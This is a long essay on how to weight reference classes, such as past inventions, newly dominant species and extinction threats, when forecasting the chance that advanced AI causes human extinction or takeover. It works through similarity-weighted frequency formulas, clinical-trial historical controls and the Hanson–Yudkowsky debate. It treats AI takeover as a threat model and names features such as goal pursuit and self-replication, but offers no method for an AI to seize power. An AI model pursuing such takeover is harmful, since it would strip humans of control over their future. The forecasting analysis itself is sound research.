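# Weighting Reference Classes for Advanced AI by Shared Causal Features

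## What is a reference class, and why does advanced AI fit several at once?

A reference class is a set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case in order to estimate a probability. Insurers use reference classes to price cover against car theft, and surgeons use them to tell patients how dangerous an operation is. In recent years a few forecasters have used the method to estimate how likely advanced AI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, is to kill all humans or take control of most of the resources that humans now have. This is much harder because neither has ever happened. Forecasters have to use other kinds of cases, such as the history of inventions or the fate of other animals after humans arrived, and their estimates depend heavily on which cases they choose.

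Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 operations of one kind. Each operation is a case, meaning one past event together with its features and its outcome. A feature is any property on which a forecaster can compare cases, such as the patient's age or the surgeon's name. The outcome is whatever the forecaster wants to predict, here whether the patient died within a month. If 30 of the 1,000 patients died, the base rate (the share of cases in the class in which the outcome occurred) is 3%. A doctor who knows only that the next patient needs this operation should put the patient's risk of death at about 3%. That figure can serve as a prior, the probability a person holds before taking more specific evidence into account. If a scan then shows a weak heart, the doctor raises the estimate.

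### The reference class problem

Now suppose the patient is 82. The hospital has operated on 50 people over eighty and 5 of them died, which puts her risk at 10%. But her surgeon has done 200 of the 1,000 operations and lost only 2 patients, which puts it at 1%. The same surgeon has operated on four people over eighty and all of them lived, which puts it at zero. She belongs to all of these classes, and the arithmetic is right in each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event can belong to many classes, and its probability depends on which one we use.

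Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, recommended choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A narrower class can fit the patient more closely, but it contains fewer cases. Four survivals are weak evidence, because a surgeon whose true death rate with such patients was 10% would still see four survivors in a row about two times in three. Narrowing also does not help the doctor choose between the over-eighties and the surgeon's own patients, because neither group contains the other.

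In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem, which many people have treated as a defect of frequentism alone, affects rival theories of probability in other forms. Frequentism defines a probability as the share of cases in a class in which something happens, so there is no number until someone picks the class. The classical theory divides the number of favourable possibilities by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. For example, rain has a probability of one half if the options are rain and no rain, and one third if they are rain, snow and dry. Logical theories measure how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, but leave open what to count as the evidence. Propensity theories treat probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but the patient is part of several set-ups at once (this operation,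 this operation in this surgeon's hands, this operation on an 82-year-old body).

Subjectivists hold that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If they require beliefs to match the record of similar cases, they must say which cases. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, they avoid this problem, but their theory no longer explains why anyone should act on a probability. Hájek calls accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory" theories.

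He did think that part of the problem goes away. If every probability is conditional, so that a patient has a probability of death only given some description, then 10% and 1% do not conflict, because they answer different questions. But the patient still needs to know which of these probabilities should guide her decision about the operation. Devanesan, in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), makes the same point about medicine. He argues against the proposal that doctors can avoid the difficulty by reading a probability about one patient as a degree of belief instead of a propensity, because the doctor still needs to know which facts ought to constrain the belief.

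The reference class problem is easier to manage for people who make thousands of predictions at once, as lenders and insurers do. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, purely statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large batch of predictions, but they cannot solve it for any individual one. A forecaster who asks about catastrophe from advanced AI has an individual case that isn't part of such a batch.

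### The outside view and the inside view

Despite the problem, there are good reasons to start from past cases. *Beware the ‘inside view’*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gives the best-known example. In the 1970s, Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member to write down privately when the group would finish a draft, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar groups had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's group slightly below average. Fox had known this when he made his own optimistic estimate, but had not connected the two. The book took another eight years.

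Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's first approach the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case, such as the number of chapters left and the speed of work so far. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases. In Kahneman's version, the record supplies only a baseline, which the forecaster adjusts for the particulars of the case, as the doctor does with the scan. Forecasters have since stretched "outside view" to cover deferring to experts, extending trend lines and distrusting strange-sounding claims. These habits may be sensible, but they lack the support that the original method has.

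That support comes largely from research on plans. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that forecasts built on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. It is much less clear which way the inside view errs in forecasts of a new kind of disaster. Kahneman also called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke, and claimed only that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

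Choosing a reference class for the textbook was easy, but Kahneman discussed harder cases in an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). He asked whether someone predicting a film's success should look at the director's earlier films or at other films of the same genre, and he thought there was no single answer. His advice, which he guessed the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg would also give, was to pick several classes and compare them. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster needs to think more. The classes that fit advanced AI give very different forecasts.

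### The classes that forecasters have proposed for AI

The fullest collection comes from Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, who gathered past cases bearing on superhuman artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He describes the work as rough and non-academic, and offers its results as a starting point for adjustment. His main classes are these:

- Major inventions. AI is a technology that people design, build and sell, so this is perhaps the class in which it most obviously belongs.
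- Newly dominant species. Humans owe their power over other animals largely to intelligence, and advanced AI would be a newcomer with the same kind of advantage over humans.
- Alleged extinction threats. Some people argue that AI could end humanity, as others have argued about asteroids, supernovae and engineered pandemics.
- States and corporations. These are organised bodies that can do what no individual can, so in a loose sense people already live among superhuman agents.
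- Present AI systems. They are the closest thing to advanced AI that anyone can observe.

Freitas-Groff also looks at defects in consumer products such as cars and medicines, though he considers that class much less informative. In a comment on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader proposed adding the other human species, such as the Neanderthals, that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. The reader reasoned that these species lived much as *Homo sapiens* did and competed for the same things, and that AI might compete with humans more directly than humans did with elephants. Freitas-Groff agreed that the comparison was apt, but he left it out as a separate class because the causes of those extinctions are so unclear. Instead, he gave somewhat more weight to the general class of species.

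Each of these memberships can be challenged. Humans drove other animals extinct through hunting, habitat loss and disease, and AI might do none of these. Freitas-Groff answers that all three are instances of a species spreading through an environment without regard for its neighbours, which is what people fear from AI. Asteroids are accidents, whereas an AI that pursues goals could react to human attempts to stop it. But the danger from asteroids is well established and the danger from AI is not, so this class could understate or overstate AI's danger. For the class of inventions, someone has to decide which ones would have looked threatening before anyone knew how they turned out.

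The estimate depends heavily on which class we choose. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction within fifty years range from about 0.005% for the alleged threats to nearly 7% for newly dominant species. The reference class problem also arises within each class. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans spread, but if the class includes every living primate species, nearly all of which have driven nothing to extinction, the average per species falls to about 0.1%.

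Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they see as the main uncertainties. They are right that no list of past cases contains a close match. A strict forecaster would call a comparison an analogy, not a reference class, when the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Most of the classes above probably fail that test. Freitas-Groff grants that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented, but he thinks that it fits loosely into several classes and that it is informative to see which of them a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. That seems a fair defence of using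 reference classes to locate disagreements, though a weaker defence of any particular number.

### Extinction and takeover

A simpler reason for part of the spread between classes is that they do not all measure the same thing. Extinction is the death of all humans, while takeover is AI control of most of the resources now available to humans. A species can lose control of its future without going extinct, as gorillas have. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

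The classes divide between the two outcomes as follows.

| Class | What it measures for extinction | What it measures for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | How often a threatening invention has killed everyone (never so far) | How often a major invention has transformed society |
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | Share of land, living matter and other resources that the newcomer took |
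| Alleged extinction threats | Estimated chance that the threat kills everyone | Nothing |
| States and corporations | Nothing | Share of assets, spending or jobs under their control |
| Present AI systems | Extrapolation from serious AI incidents to eight billion deaths | Share of economic activity that AI could automate |

A forecaster who averages the figures within one column is at least combining answers to similar questions, but an average across both columns doesn't correspond to any particular outcome.

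Most entries in the takeover column are shares, not probabilities. If governments control 20% of some economy, it does not follow that AI has a 20% chance of taking over. Freitas-Groff interprets his takeover figures as the fraction of civilisation's future value that will depend on what AI systems do. On that interpretation, a large share is compatible with human autonomy, provided that humans decide what the systems do with the resources. He therefore treats takeover as broader than existential risk, which covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because AI control of resources could in principle leave people better off. Extinction is narrower than existential risk, because people could survive and still lose all say over their future.

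### Three rules for weighting the classes

After choosing an outcome and several reference classes that bear on it, a forecaster needs a rule for how much weight to give each class. Without one, the argument turns into what forecasters call reference class tennis, where each side cites the class whose base rate supports its position.

The simplest rule is to weight each reference class by its number of cases. In the hospital example, the full record of 1,000 operations would then outweigh the four that best match the patient. Larger samples give steadier rates, which is an advantage when the cases are alike. Applied to AI, the rule would give most of the weight to inventions, because history contains many inventions but only one species, humans, that came to dominate the planet.

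Another rule is to weight by overall resemblance, counting every property that the old and new cases share. The 82-year-old then resembles other elderly patients, but also patients who had the same surname or the same bed. For AI, the rule would probably favour present systems, which are likely to share chips, developers and training methods with whatever comes next.

The remaining rule counts only causal features, those that change how likely the outcome is through a mechanism someone can state. Age qualifies, because older hearts and lungs recover less well from surgery. The surname is a surface feature, which two cases can share without it affecting the outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, makes an argument that points towards this rule in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. People have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe in his sense,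 so being a technology is not in itself a reason to put AI's risk far above the historical rate. Anyone who thinks the risk is much higher has to point to something about AI that most earlier technologies lacked. The features people usually cite are that it may pursue goals, copy itself, act much faster than people can, and work in ways its makers do not understand. A forecaster who believes these features would bring about a takeover will lean towards newly dominant species, which share some of them, while one who expects any disaster to be an accident will lean towards inventions.

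## How does similarity weighting turn past cases into a probability?

One calculation covers all three rules. The forecaster gives each past case a positive number for how closely it resembles the new one, adds up the numbers for the cases in which the outcome occurred, and divides by the sum of the numbers for all cases:

p = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity of past case i to the new case, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred in that case and 0 otherwise. A similarity function assigns the values sᵢ, and p is a similarity-weighted frequency. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) motivate the formula with a doctor who has plenty of records but few or none from patients exactly like the one she is treating.

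The 82-year-old patient's doctor is in that position. The hospital's 1,000 records fall into four groups, according to whether the past patient was over eighty and whether the same surgeon operated. Suppose the doctor judges that a different surgeon halves a case's relevance and that a patient of eighty or younger cuts it to a tenth.

| Past patients | Number | Deaths | Similarity | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
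|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over eighty, same surgeon | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Over eighty, other surgeons | 46 | 5 | 0.5 | 23 | 2.5 |
| Younger, same surgeon | 196 | 2 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Younger, other surgeons | 754 | 23 | 0.05 | 37.7 | 1.15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | | 84.3 | 3.85 |

Dividing 3.85 by 84.3 gives a risk of 4.6%. If the doctor instead thinks a younger patient is only a fiftieth as relevant, the same records give 7.2%.

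If every case has the same similarity, the formula returns the plain frequency, 3%. If only exact matches count, it returns the conditional frequency, here zero deaths in four cases, as with Reichenbach's narrowest class. Other weightings fall between these extremes. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler point out in *Empirical Similarity* that there are no exact matches if the description of a case includes its date and place.

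Plain frequencies depend on a judgment of similarity, just as weighted ones do. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* that every case is unique, even the toss of a coin, so anyone who computes a frequency has already judged the cases similar enough to count equally. For example, someone who divides the number of catastrophes by the number of past technologies treats the bicycle and the nuclear reactor as equally informative about AI.

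The formula's estimate depends only on the ratios between similarities. If a forecaster becomes convinced that advanced AI is a hundred times less like every past case than she had thought, the estimate doesn't change. She has to express any doubt about whether the past is informative separately, by widening the range around the estimate. The formula also gives zero probability to anything that has never happened in the record, whatever the similarities. Billot and colleagues consider this acceptable for large databases but concede that the formula can be unreasonable for tiny ones. For example, if the only patient on record died, the formula would predict certain death for the next. No past case contains the death of all humans, so a forecaster who wants a figure above zero has to use some other event, such as the extinction of another species, as a substitute.

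### From differences to similarities

The doctor picked her four similarities by hand. With many features this becomes impractical, and forecasters need a rule that converts differences between cases into similarities. The form that Gilboa and colleagues use has two steps. It measures the distance between two cases as

d = √(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + wₘ(xₘ − xₘ′)²)

where x₁ and x₁′ are the values of the first feature in the two cases, and w₁ is the weight on that feature. The similarity is then e^(−d), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

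Suppose a forecaster compares past cases with advanced AI on two yes-or-no features, giving goal pursuit a weight of 4 and self-replication a weight of 1. A corporation pursues goals but does not copy itself, so its distance is 1 and its similarity is 0.37. A virus copies itself but does not pursue goals, so its distance is 2 and its similarity is 0.14. A steam engine does neither, so its distance is √5, or about 2.24, and its similarity is 0.11. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the distance, so a forecaster who counts only causal features sets all other weights to zero, while one who counts overall resemblance gives every feature some weight.

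The steam engine scores almost as high as the virus because a further difference adds little to a distance that is already large. If the forecaster added the two distances instead, the steam engine's distance would be 3 and its similarity 0.05. Gilboa and colleagues say they chose the square-root version for simplicity, so this part of the rule is also a choice.

Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004) give a more principled argument for the exponential in *Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function*. They assume that predictions are similarity-weighted averages and show that five conditions on those predictions all hold exactly when similarity equals e to the minus distance, for some measure of distance. Three of the conditions are that only the differences between cases matter, not where the cases lie; that cases further away in the same direction count for less; and that similarity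 is the same in both directions. The fourth, which produces the exponential, is that moving all the past cases the same distance further off along a single line leaves the prediction unchanged. The fifth limits how dissimilar two cases can be if both resemble a third. For example, if each has a similarity of 0.5 to the third, their similarity to each other is at least 0.25.

I don't think a forecaster has to accept these conditions. If only differences matter, the gap between patients aged 30 and 40 counts as much as the gap between patients aged 80 and 90, which is surely wrong for surgery. The doctor can fix this by using a different scale, such as a measure of heart function instead of years, but then much of the argument depends on the choice of scale.

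Statisticians call this formula the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a form of kernel regression. Kernel regression estimates how the average outcome varies with the features of a case, without assuming a straight line or any other fixed shape. It averages the outcomes of past cases and gives more weight to nearby ones. The kernel is the function that sets these case weights, and its bandwidth controls how fast they fall with distance. In the exponential form, the overall size of the feature weights controls this rate. If the forecaster multiplies all the feature weights by four, every distance doubles and remote cases count for less, so the estimate moves towards the conditional frequency. If she shrinks them all towards zero, it moves towards the plain frequency.

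In kernel regression, the analyst assumes a stable relation between features and outcomes and chooses the kernel on theoretical grounds to keep the error small. Gilboa and colleagues instead study how people form estimates from past cases, and they look for the similarity function that best fits the data.

### The axioms behind the formula

Billot and colleagues argue for combining cases by a weighted average. They start from a person who could assign probabilities to the possible outcomes of a new case given any database of past cases, and they impose two axioms on those probabilities.

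Invariance means that the order of the cases in the database does not matter. Recent cases can still count for more, because the date can be one of the features.

The concatenation axiom requires that when two databases are joined, the probabilities based on the joint database lie between those based on each one separately. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the idea with a patient, Mary, who asks her doctor whether an operation is more likely to succeed than to fail. Her doctor thinks it is, and so does a second doctor who reasons the same way but has worked for years at another hospital. If Mary sees no need for the two to pool their records and think again, she has accepted the principle behind the axiom.

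Billot and colleagues prove that a person's judgments satisfy both axioms if and only if they are a weighted average over cases, where each case contributes the probabilities it would suggest on its own. The judgments determine the weights except for their overall scale. The formula above follows if we also assume that an outcome that has never occurred gets a probability of zero, and that swapping the names of the outcomes only swaps their probabilities.

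The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes because its proof uses the geometry of a triangle. Suppose that an operation can end in recovery, complications or death. Each set of probabilities for these outcomes is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of one outcome. If there are three past cases, one with each outcome, each case alone would put the belief at a corner. The belief based on all three is a point inside the triangle, and its position determines the cases' relative weights.

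By concatenation, the belief based only on the recovery and the complications lies on the side of the triangle between those two corners. Adding the death to the database must bring the belief to M, so the belief without the death also lies on the straight line that runs from the death corner through M. The two lines cross at a single point, which must be that belief. Billot and colleagues repeat the step for smaller and smaller triangles until the weights determine the belief for every mixture of cases. With only two outcomes, all beliefs would lie on one line, so there would be no crossing points and the axioms would not determine the weights.

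A forecast of catastrophe or no catastrophe has only two outcomes. A forecaster could get round this by separating extinction, takeover without extinction and neither, if she has cases that bear on all three. The axioms in *Empirical Similarity* cover the two-outcome question directly. They start from rankings of possible estimates, such as the judgment that 4% fits the records better than 6%. If 4% fits better on each of two sets of records, it must fit better on both together. When all the past cases share the same features, the estimate closer to the plain average must fit better. Together with two further technical conditions, these axioms again imply a similarity-weighted average.

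Neither result determines which similarity function to use. The theorem recovers the function implicit in a person's judgments, so two doctors can both satisfy the axioms and disagree about whether the surgeon matters. Billot and colleagues compare this to the standard axioms for Bayesian reasoning, which imply that a rational person has a prior but do not specify which prior. They regard the choice of function as an empirical question, to be answered by fitting the function to past data.

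Similarity weighting replaces the problem of choosing a probability with the problem of choosing a measure of similarity. Gilboa and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the problem, but they call it a step forward because data can bear on similarity. Even though the data are much poorer for AI, the formula can at least help people see whether they disagree about the records, the features or the weights.

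A careful person would also reject concatenation in some situations, the simplest of which involves trends. Suppose the outcome occurred in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of past cases where a feature had the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. For a new case with a value of 5, most people would say 50%. A similarity-weighted average cannot exceed 40%, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. This limitation is serious for AI because many people who worry about advanced AI expect the danger to grow with capability, and advanced AI would by definition be more capable than the systems on record. A forecaster who shares that view has to add the trend separately.

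The axiom also fails when someone is still learning what makes cases similar. A doctor who studies two hospitals' records together may notice what the failures have in common, although neither set of records was large enough to show it alone. Gilboa and colleagues admit that this is a problem for their proposal, which learns the similarity function by fitting it to data. They suggest updating the function only at intervals, but describe this solution as awkward.

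Finally, the formula treats past cases as evidence about the new case but not as causes of it. Mary can reasonably assume that other patients' operations do not affect hers. An investor estimating the probability of another war in the Middle East cannot make that assumption, because each war changes the aims and military thinking of the countries that might fight the next one. AI is probably more like the wars than the operations, because developers change their systems after an incident, and an accident with a current model could make a later disaster less likely.

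### Case-based decision theory

Gilboa and Schmeidler, two of the same economists, have a theory of choice that resembles the formula above but scores acts instead of estimating a probability. In *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, a person who faces a problem recalls similar past problems, the acts that people chose in them and the results. To score an available act, she takes each case in which someone chose it, multiplies the similarity of the old problem to the new one by the utility of the result (a number for how good or bad it was), and adds up the products. One of their examples is President Clinton's decision about intervening in Bosnia. Sending in troops would score higher because of the similarity to the Gulf War, which most people counted as a success, and lower because of the similarity to Vietnam.

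The result is a score for an act, not a probability. The score is a sum, so it also favors acts that people have chosen often. Suppose act A has yielded a payoff of 1 on ten occasions and act B a payoff of 4 on two, all in equally similar problems. A scores 10 and B scores 8. Gilboa and Schmeidler reduce this effect by subtracting an aspiration level from each payoff, so that payoffs below the level count against an act. If the level is 2, A scores −10 and B scores 4. They also consider averaging the payoffs, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 4, but a single case that barely resembles the current problem can then determine an act's whole score.

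Prediction is a special case of choice in which a person's guess has no effect on what happens. A past eclipse would have occurred whatever anyone had predicted, so each past case bears on every possible prediction, not just the one somebody made. Predictors can then rank outcomes by adding up the support each past case gives them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2002) show in *Cognitive Foundations of Probability* that ranking events by their plain frequency is a special case of this method.

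The difference matters if a forecast is meant to inform a decision. A similarity-weighted frequency might give an estimate of the risk from advanced AI, but a government could not decide from that estimate alone whether to slow development. Case-based decision theory addresses that question. It would use a different set of cases, those in which governments restricted a technology or left it alone, and compare how well each choice turned out.

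### How a large class wins by number

In the hospital table, the 754 patients who differ from the 82-year-old in both age and surgeon each have a similarity of only 0.05, but together they make up 45% of the total weight. Likewise, 500 cases with a similarity of 0.01 weigh as much as 5 cases with a similarity of 1.

A long list of past inventions can therefore outweigh a few close analogues to AI, even if the forecaster considers every invention on the list nearly irrelevant. The probability also depends on how she draws up the list. If counting each generation of steam engine as a separate invention lengthens it from 500 cases to 1,000, its share of the total weight rises from a half to two thirds, although she has learned nothing new. Gilboa and colleagues describe the same difficulty with wars, where someone has to decide whether to count a three-year war as one case or three.

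A forecaster can avoid this by weighting classes instead of individual cases. She computes the base rate within each class, decides how much weight each class should get, and takes the weighted average. Adding more inventions then doesn't change the weight of that class. But she needs some basis for choosing the weights, and ignoring the number of cases entirely would be a mistake, because a rate based on 500 cases is steadier than one based on 5.

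A standard argument from statistics shows how to balance the two considerations. Suppose that the close class has the right underlying rate for the new case, but is so small that its observed rate is noisy. Call the variance of that observed rate v₁. The distant class has an observed rate with a smaller variance, v₂, but its underlying rate is off by an amount b, its bias. The forecaster puts a weight w on the distant class and 1 − w on the close one. If the two samples are independent, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

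(1 − w)²v₁ + w²v₂ + w²b²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (1 − w)v₁ = w(v₂ + b²), and therefore the best weight on the distant class is

w = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + b²)

Suppose there are 5 close cases and 500 distant ones, each with a variance of 0.09, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome that happens 10% of the time. Then v₁ is 0.09/5 = 0.018 and v₂ is 0.09/500 = 0.00018. The table shows the best weight for three sizes of bias, and the similarity each distant case would need in the original formula to produce that weight. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, and it would be 0.134 if the forecaster used only the 5 close cases.

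| Bias of the distant class | Best weight on the distant class | Implied similarity per distant case | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

With no bias, the best policy is to count all 505 cases equally, so the large class should dominate the estimate. With a bias of 0.3, adding the 500 cases to the 5 barely improves the estimate.

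The best similarity for each distant case is σ²/(σ² + n₂b²), where σ² is the variance per case, n₂ is the number of distant cases, and b is their bias. This similarity falls as n₂ grows, and together the distant cases never count for more than σ²/b² close cases, however many there are. With σ² = 0.09, that limit is 9 close cases for a bias of 0.1 and 1 for a bias of 0.3.

Adding cases from a distant class helps only up to a limit, because they all share the same bias, which does not average out as random noise does. If past inventions were safer than AI because none of them pursued goals, a forecaster cannot correct for that by adding more inventions without goals. Giving each case a fixed similarity is reasonable when the cases differ from the new one in many unrelated ways, some of which raise the rate and some of which lower it. When they all differ from it in the same way, it is better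 to weight the class as a whole.

Judging similarity is a way of guessing b. A forecaster who calls a class dissimilar should mean that its rate is probably far from the rate for the new case. A difference that does not affect the outcome, such as the patient's surname, adds nothing to b and should not reduce a class's weight.

The formula simplifies the forecaster's real position in a few respects:

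- She does not know b. If she knew that a class's rate was 0.1 too low, she would just add 0.1. Usually she can guess the likely size of the bias but not its direction, in which case the same formula holds with her expected value of b² in place of b².
- The close class may be biased as well. If its bias has a typical size of 0.2 and is unrelated to the distant class's bias of 0.3, the best weight on the distant class rises from 0.17 to 0.39. If every class is off in the same direction, because all past cases lack something that AI has, no set of positive weights can fix it.
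- The numbers depend on how rare the outcome is. If it happens about 1% of the time, five close cases will usually contain no instance of it. Then a distant class of 500 deserves a weight of about 0.94 even if its rate is off by a full percentage point, which is as much as the true rate itself.

The last item makes me somewhat more sympathetic to large, loosely related classes, at least for people who think the chance of catastrophe is low. However, a miss of half a percentage point adds very little to squared error, even though it matters a great deal when the outcome is the death of everyone.

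### Historical patients in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have faced this trade-off for decades. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control group that receives the existing treatment or a placebo. Earlier trials often contain many control patients with the same disease. Adding these historical controls to the analysis lets researchers recruit fewer new ones, which is especially useful for rare diseases, where they may not find enough patients otherwise. The historical controls are a large but somewhat dissimilar reference class, while the trial's own control group is a small, more similar one.

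Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, trace the practice to criteria that the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1976. Among other things, the investigators running the new study should also have run the earlier one, on similar patients and at roughly the same time. Real data only occasionally meet the criteria exactly, so Hatswell and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail test with questions about how the studies differ, which help an analyst decide whether to adjust the historical data or discard them.

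Trial statisticians call the bias drift, and most of the questions concern its possible causes. Supportive care improves, so the same treatment gives better results. Screening finds a disease earlier, so the average patient looks healthier. Bacteria become resistant to a drug. Researchers redefine what counts as a response to treatment, so the old and new figures no longer measure the same thing. Some differences are so serious that no adjustment helps. If only one of two trials made patients stop their previous treatment for a period before joining, everyone in that trial had to survive that period to be counted.

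Their worked example is cetuximab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer. The main trial had 329 patients at 11 European centres and compared cetuximab alone with cetuximab plus an older drug, irinotecan. The combination produced a response in 22.9% of patients against 10.8% for cetuximab alone, but the trial had no group on standard care. Another team later reviewed the notes of 66 patients who received standard care at the three largest centres. Hatswell and colleagues consider this a sensible attempt, but point out that the three centres may not represent the other eight. The published study also does not describe the patients' characteristics, and it reports only survival, so nobody can compare response rates.

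The statistical methods they list range from discarding the historical data, which amounts to assuming a very large b, to simple pooling, which assumes that b is zero. They think pooling is rarely justified. The power prior is one of the methods in between. The analyst raises the likelihood of the historical data (the probability of those data, given each possible value of the true rate) to a power between 0 and 1 before combining it with the new data. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of historical patients and deaths by that power. With a power of 0.018, 500 historical patients count as 9, which is what the formula above recommends for a bias of 0.1. Apart from what the analyst's starting prior adds, a power prior with a fixed power is therefore a similarity-weighted frequency in which every historical patient has the same similarity.

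In most versions of these intermediate methods, the analyst compares the death rate in the trial's own control group with the historical rate, and gives the historical patients less weight the further apart the two rates are. In simulations, such methods can account reasonably well for differences between studies, though Hatswell and colleagues note that none of them guarantees the usual 5% limit on false positives.

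The comparison works only because the trial has some current control patients. The analyst gets a poor estimate of b from five such patients and a decent one from fifty. Advanced AI has no current cases, so a forecaster has to guess the bias of each class from its features, by asking which differences between the old cases and AI would have changed the outcome.

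## What makes a shared feature causal rather than superficial?

A forecaster has to tell causal features from surface ones to say which differences would have changed the outcome, and people disagree about how to do that. The best-known argument over it about AI began in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could quickly make itself far more capable. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

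Hanson relied on history, which he saw as long periods of steady growth separated by a few jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought another jump was perhaps overdue, and that growth after it would have a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky doubted that these events had enough in common with a self-improving AI to support any such figure.

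### Yudkowsky's case for similar causes

Yudkowsky argued that we can expect similar outcomes only from similar causes. A computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition and arranged the transistors to perform it. The beads of solder on the chip look a little like the beads of an abacus, but this resemblance plays no part in the chip's ability to add.

The outside view works for a student's homework because the causes stay the same. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky imagines a student who planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. If the student plans to finish the next one 8 days early, we should expect it 1 day early. We may not know why the student never finishes as early as planned, but the reason is probably the same each time. Someone who always finishes Christmas shopping one day early can't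 assume that the same causes will lead them to finish a textbook one day early.

His dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* shows what happens without that assurance. A character called Plato argues that, since waking follows sleep, life must follow death. His opponent asks why death is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not light itself again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs in the same class as sleep, his opponent does not, and neither can persuade the other. Yudkowsky proposes arguing instead about what happens inside the process, so that people at least disagree about the same thing.

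He also proposed a test, which counts a pattern as superficial if someone extends it past a change in the causes that produce it. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He wouldn't have bet against anyone who, in 2008, extended the trend to 2015. But human engineers produced the trend, and its pace presumably depends on how fast they think. Extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster assumes that one of its main causes doesn't matter. So the same pattern can be reliable for one forecast and superficial for another, depending on whether its causes change in between.

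Yudkowsky acknowledged that the method supports only loose conclusions, such as "progress should speed up", and only when the causal argument is very lopsided. He also could not think of a historical case in which a trend and a causal argument had conflicted, so he had no track record to show that the causal argument is usually right.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples now looks weaker. In 2008 he mocked people who built neural networks (programs made of many simple connected units) and expected them to be intelligent because brains also consist of many connected units. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the resemblance never explained why some networks work and most do not. Even so, the brain was a better rough guide than his argument implied. Calling a resemblance superficial is risky when nobody yet knows which causes matter.

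### Hanson's case for useful abstractions

Hanson rejected the contrast between surface and depth. He thought that all reasoning about new things uses abstractions, meaning descriptions that keep some details and drop others, and that we should ask which abstractions suit the purpose. In his example, calculating how hard a hammer strikes requires its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. Estimating the cost of carrying it in a toolkit requires its volume and mass, and judging it as a wall decoration requires its texture and colours. If a hammer and a mask have similar textures and colours, the resemblance is superficial for packing a toolkit but relevant for decorating a wall.

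Yudkowsky thought the hammer example supported his side. Volume and mass are not quite the right features for the toolkit, because a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would still be a nuisance to carry. We notice this because we can picture packing the pin, so we are already using a causal model to choose the features. He made the same complaint about putting brains, farming, industry and AI into one class, which requires a causal judgment before any counting. He also pointed out that Hanson's examples all assess the hammer directly, rather than predicting something about it from a group of other objects, as the growth argument does with AI.

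Two of Hanson's replies are harder to answer. One is that a good abstraction need not describe causes in detail. Growth economists use quantities such as total labour without tracing what each worker does, and Hanson noted that thousands of researchers had tested these tools over decades on many different systems.

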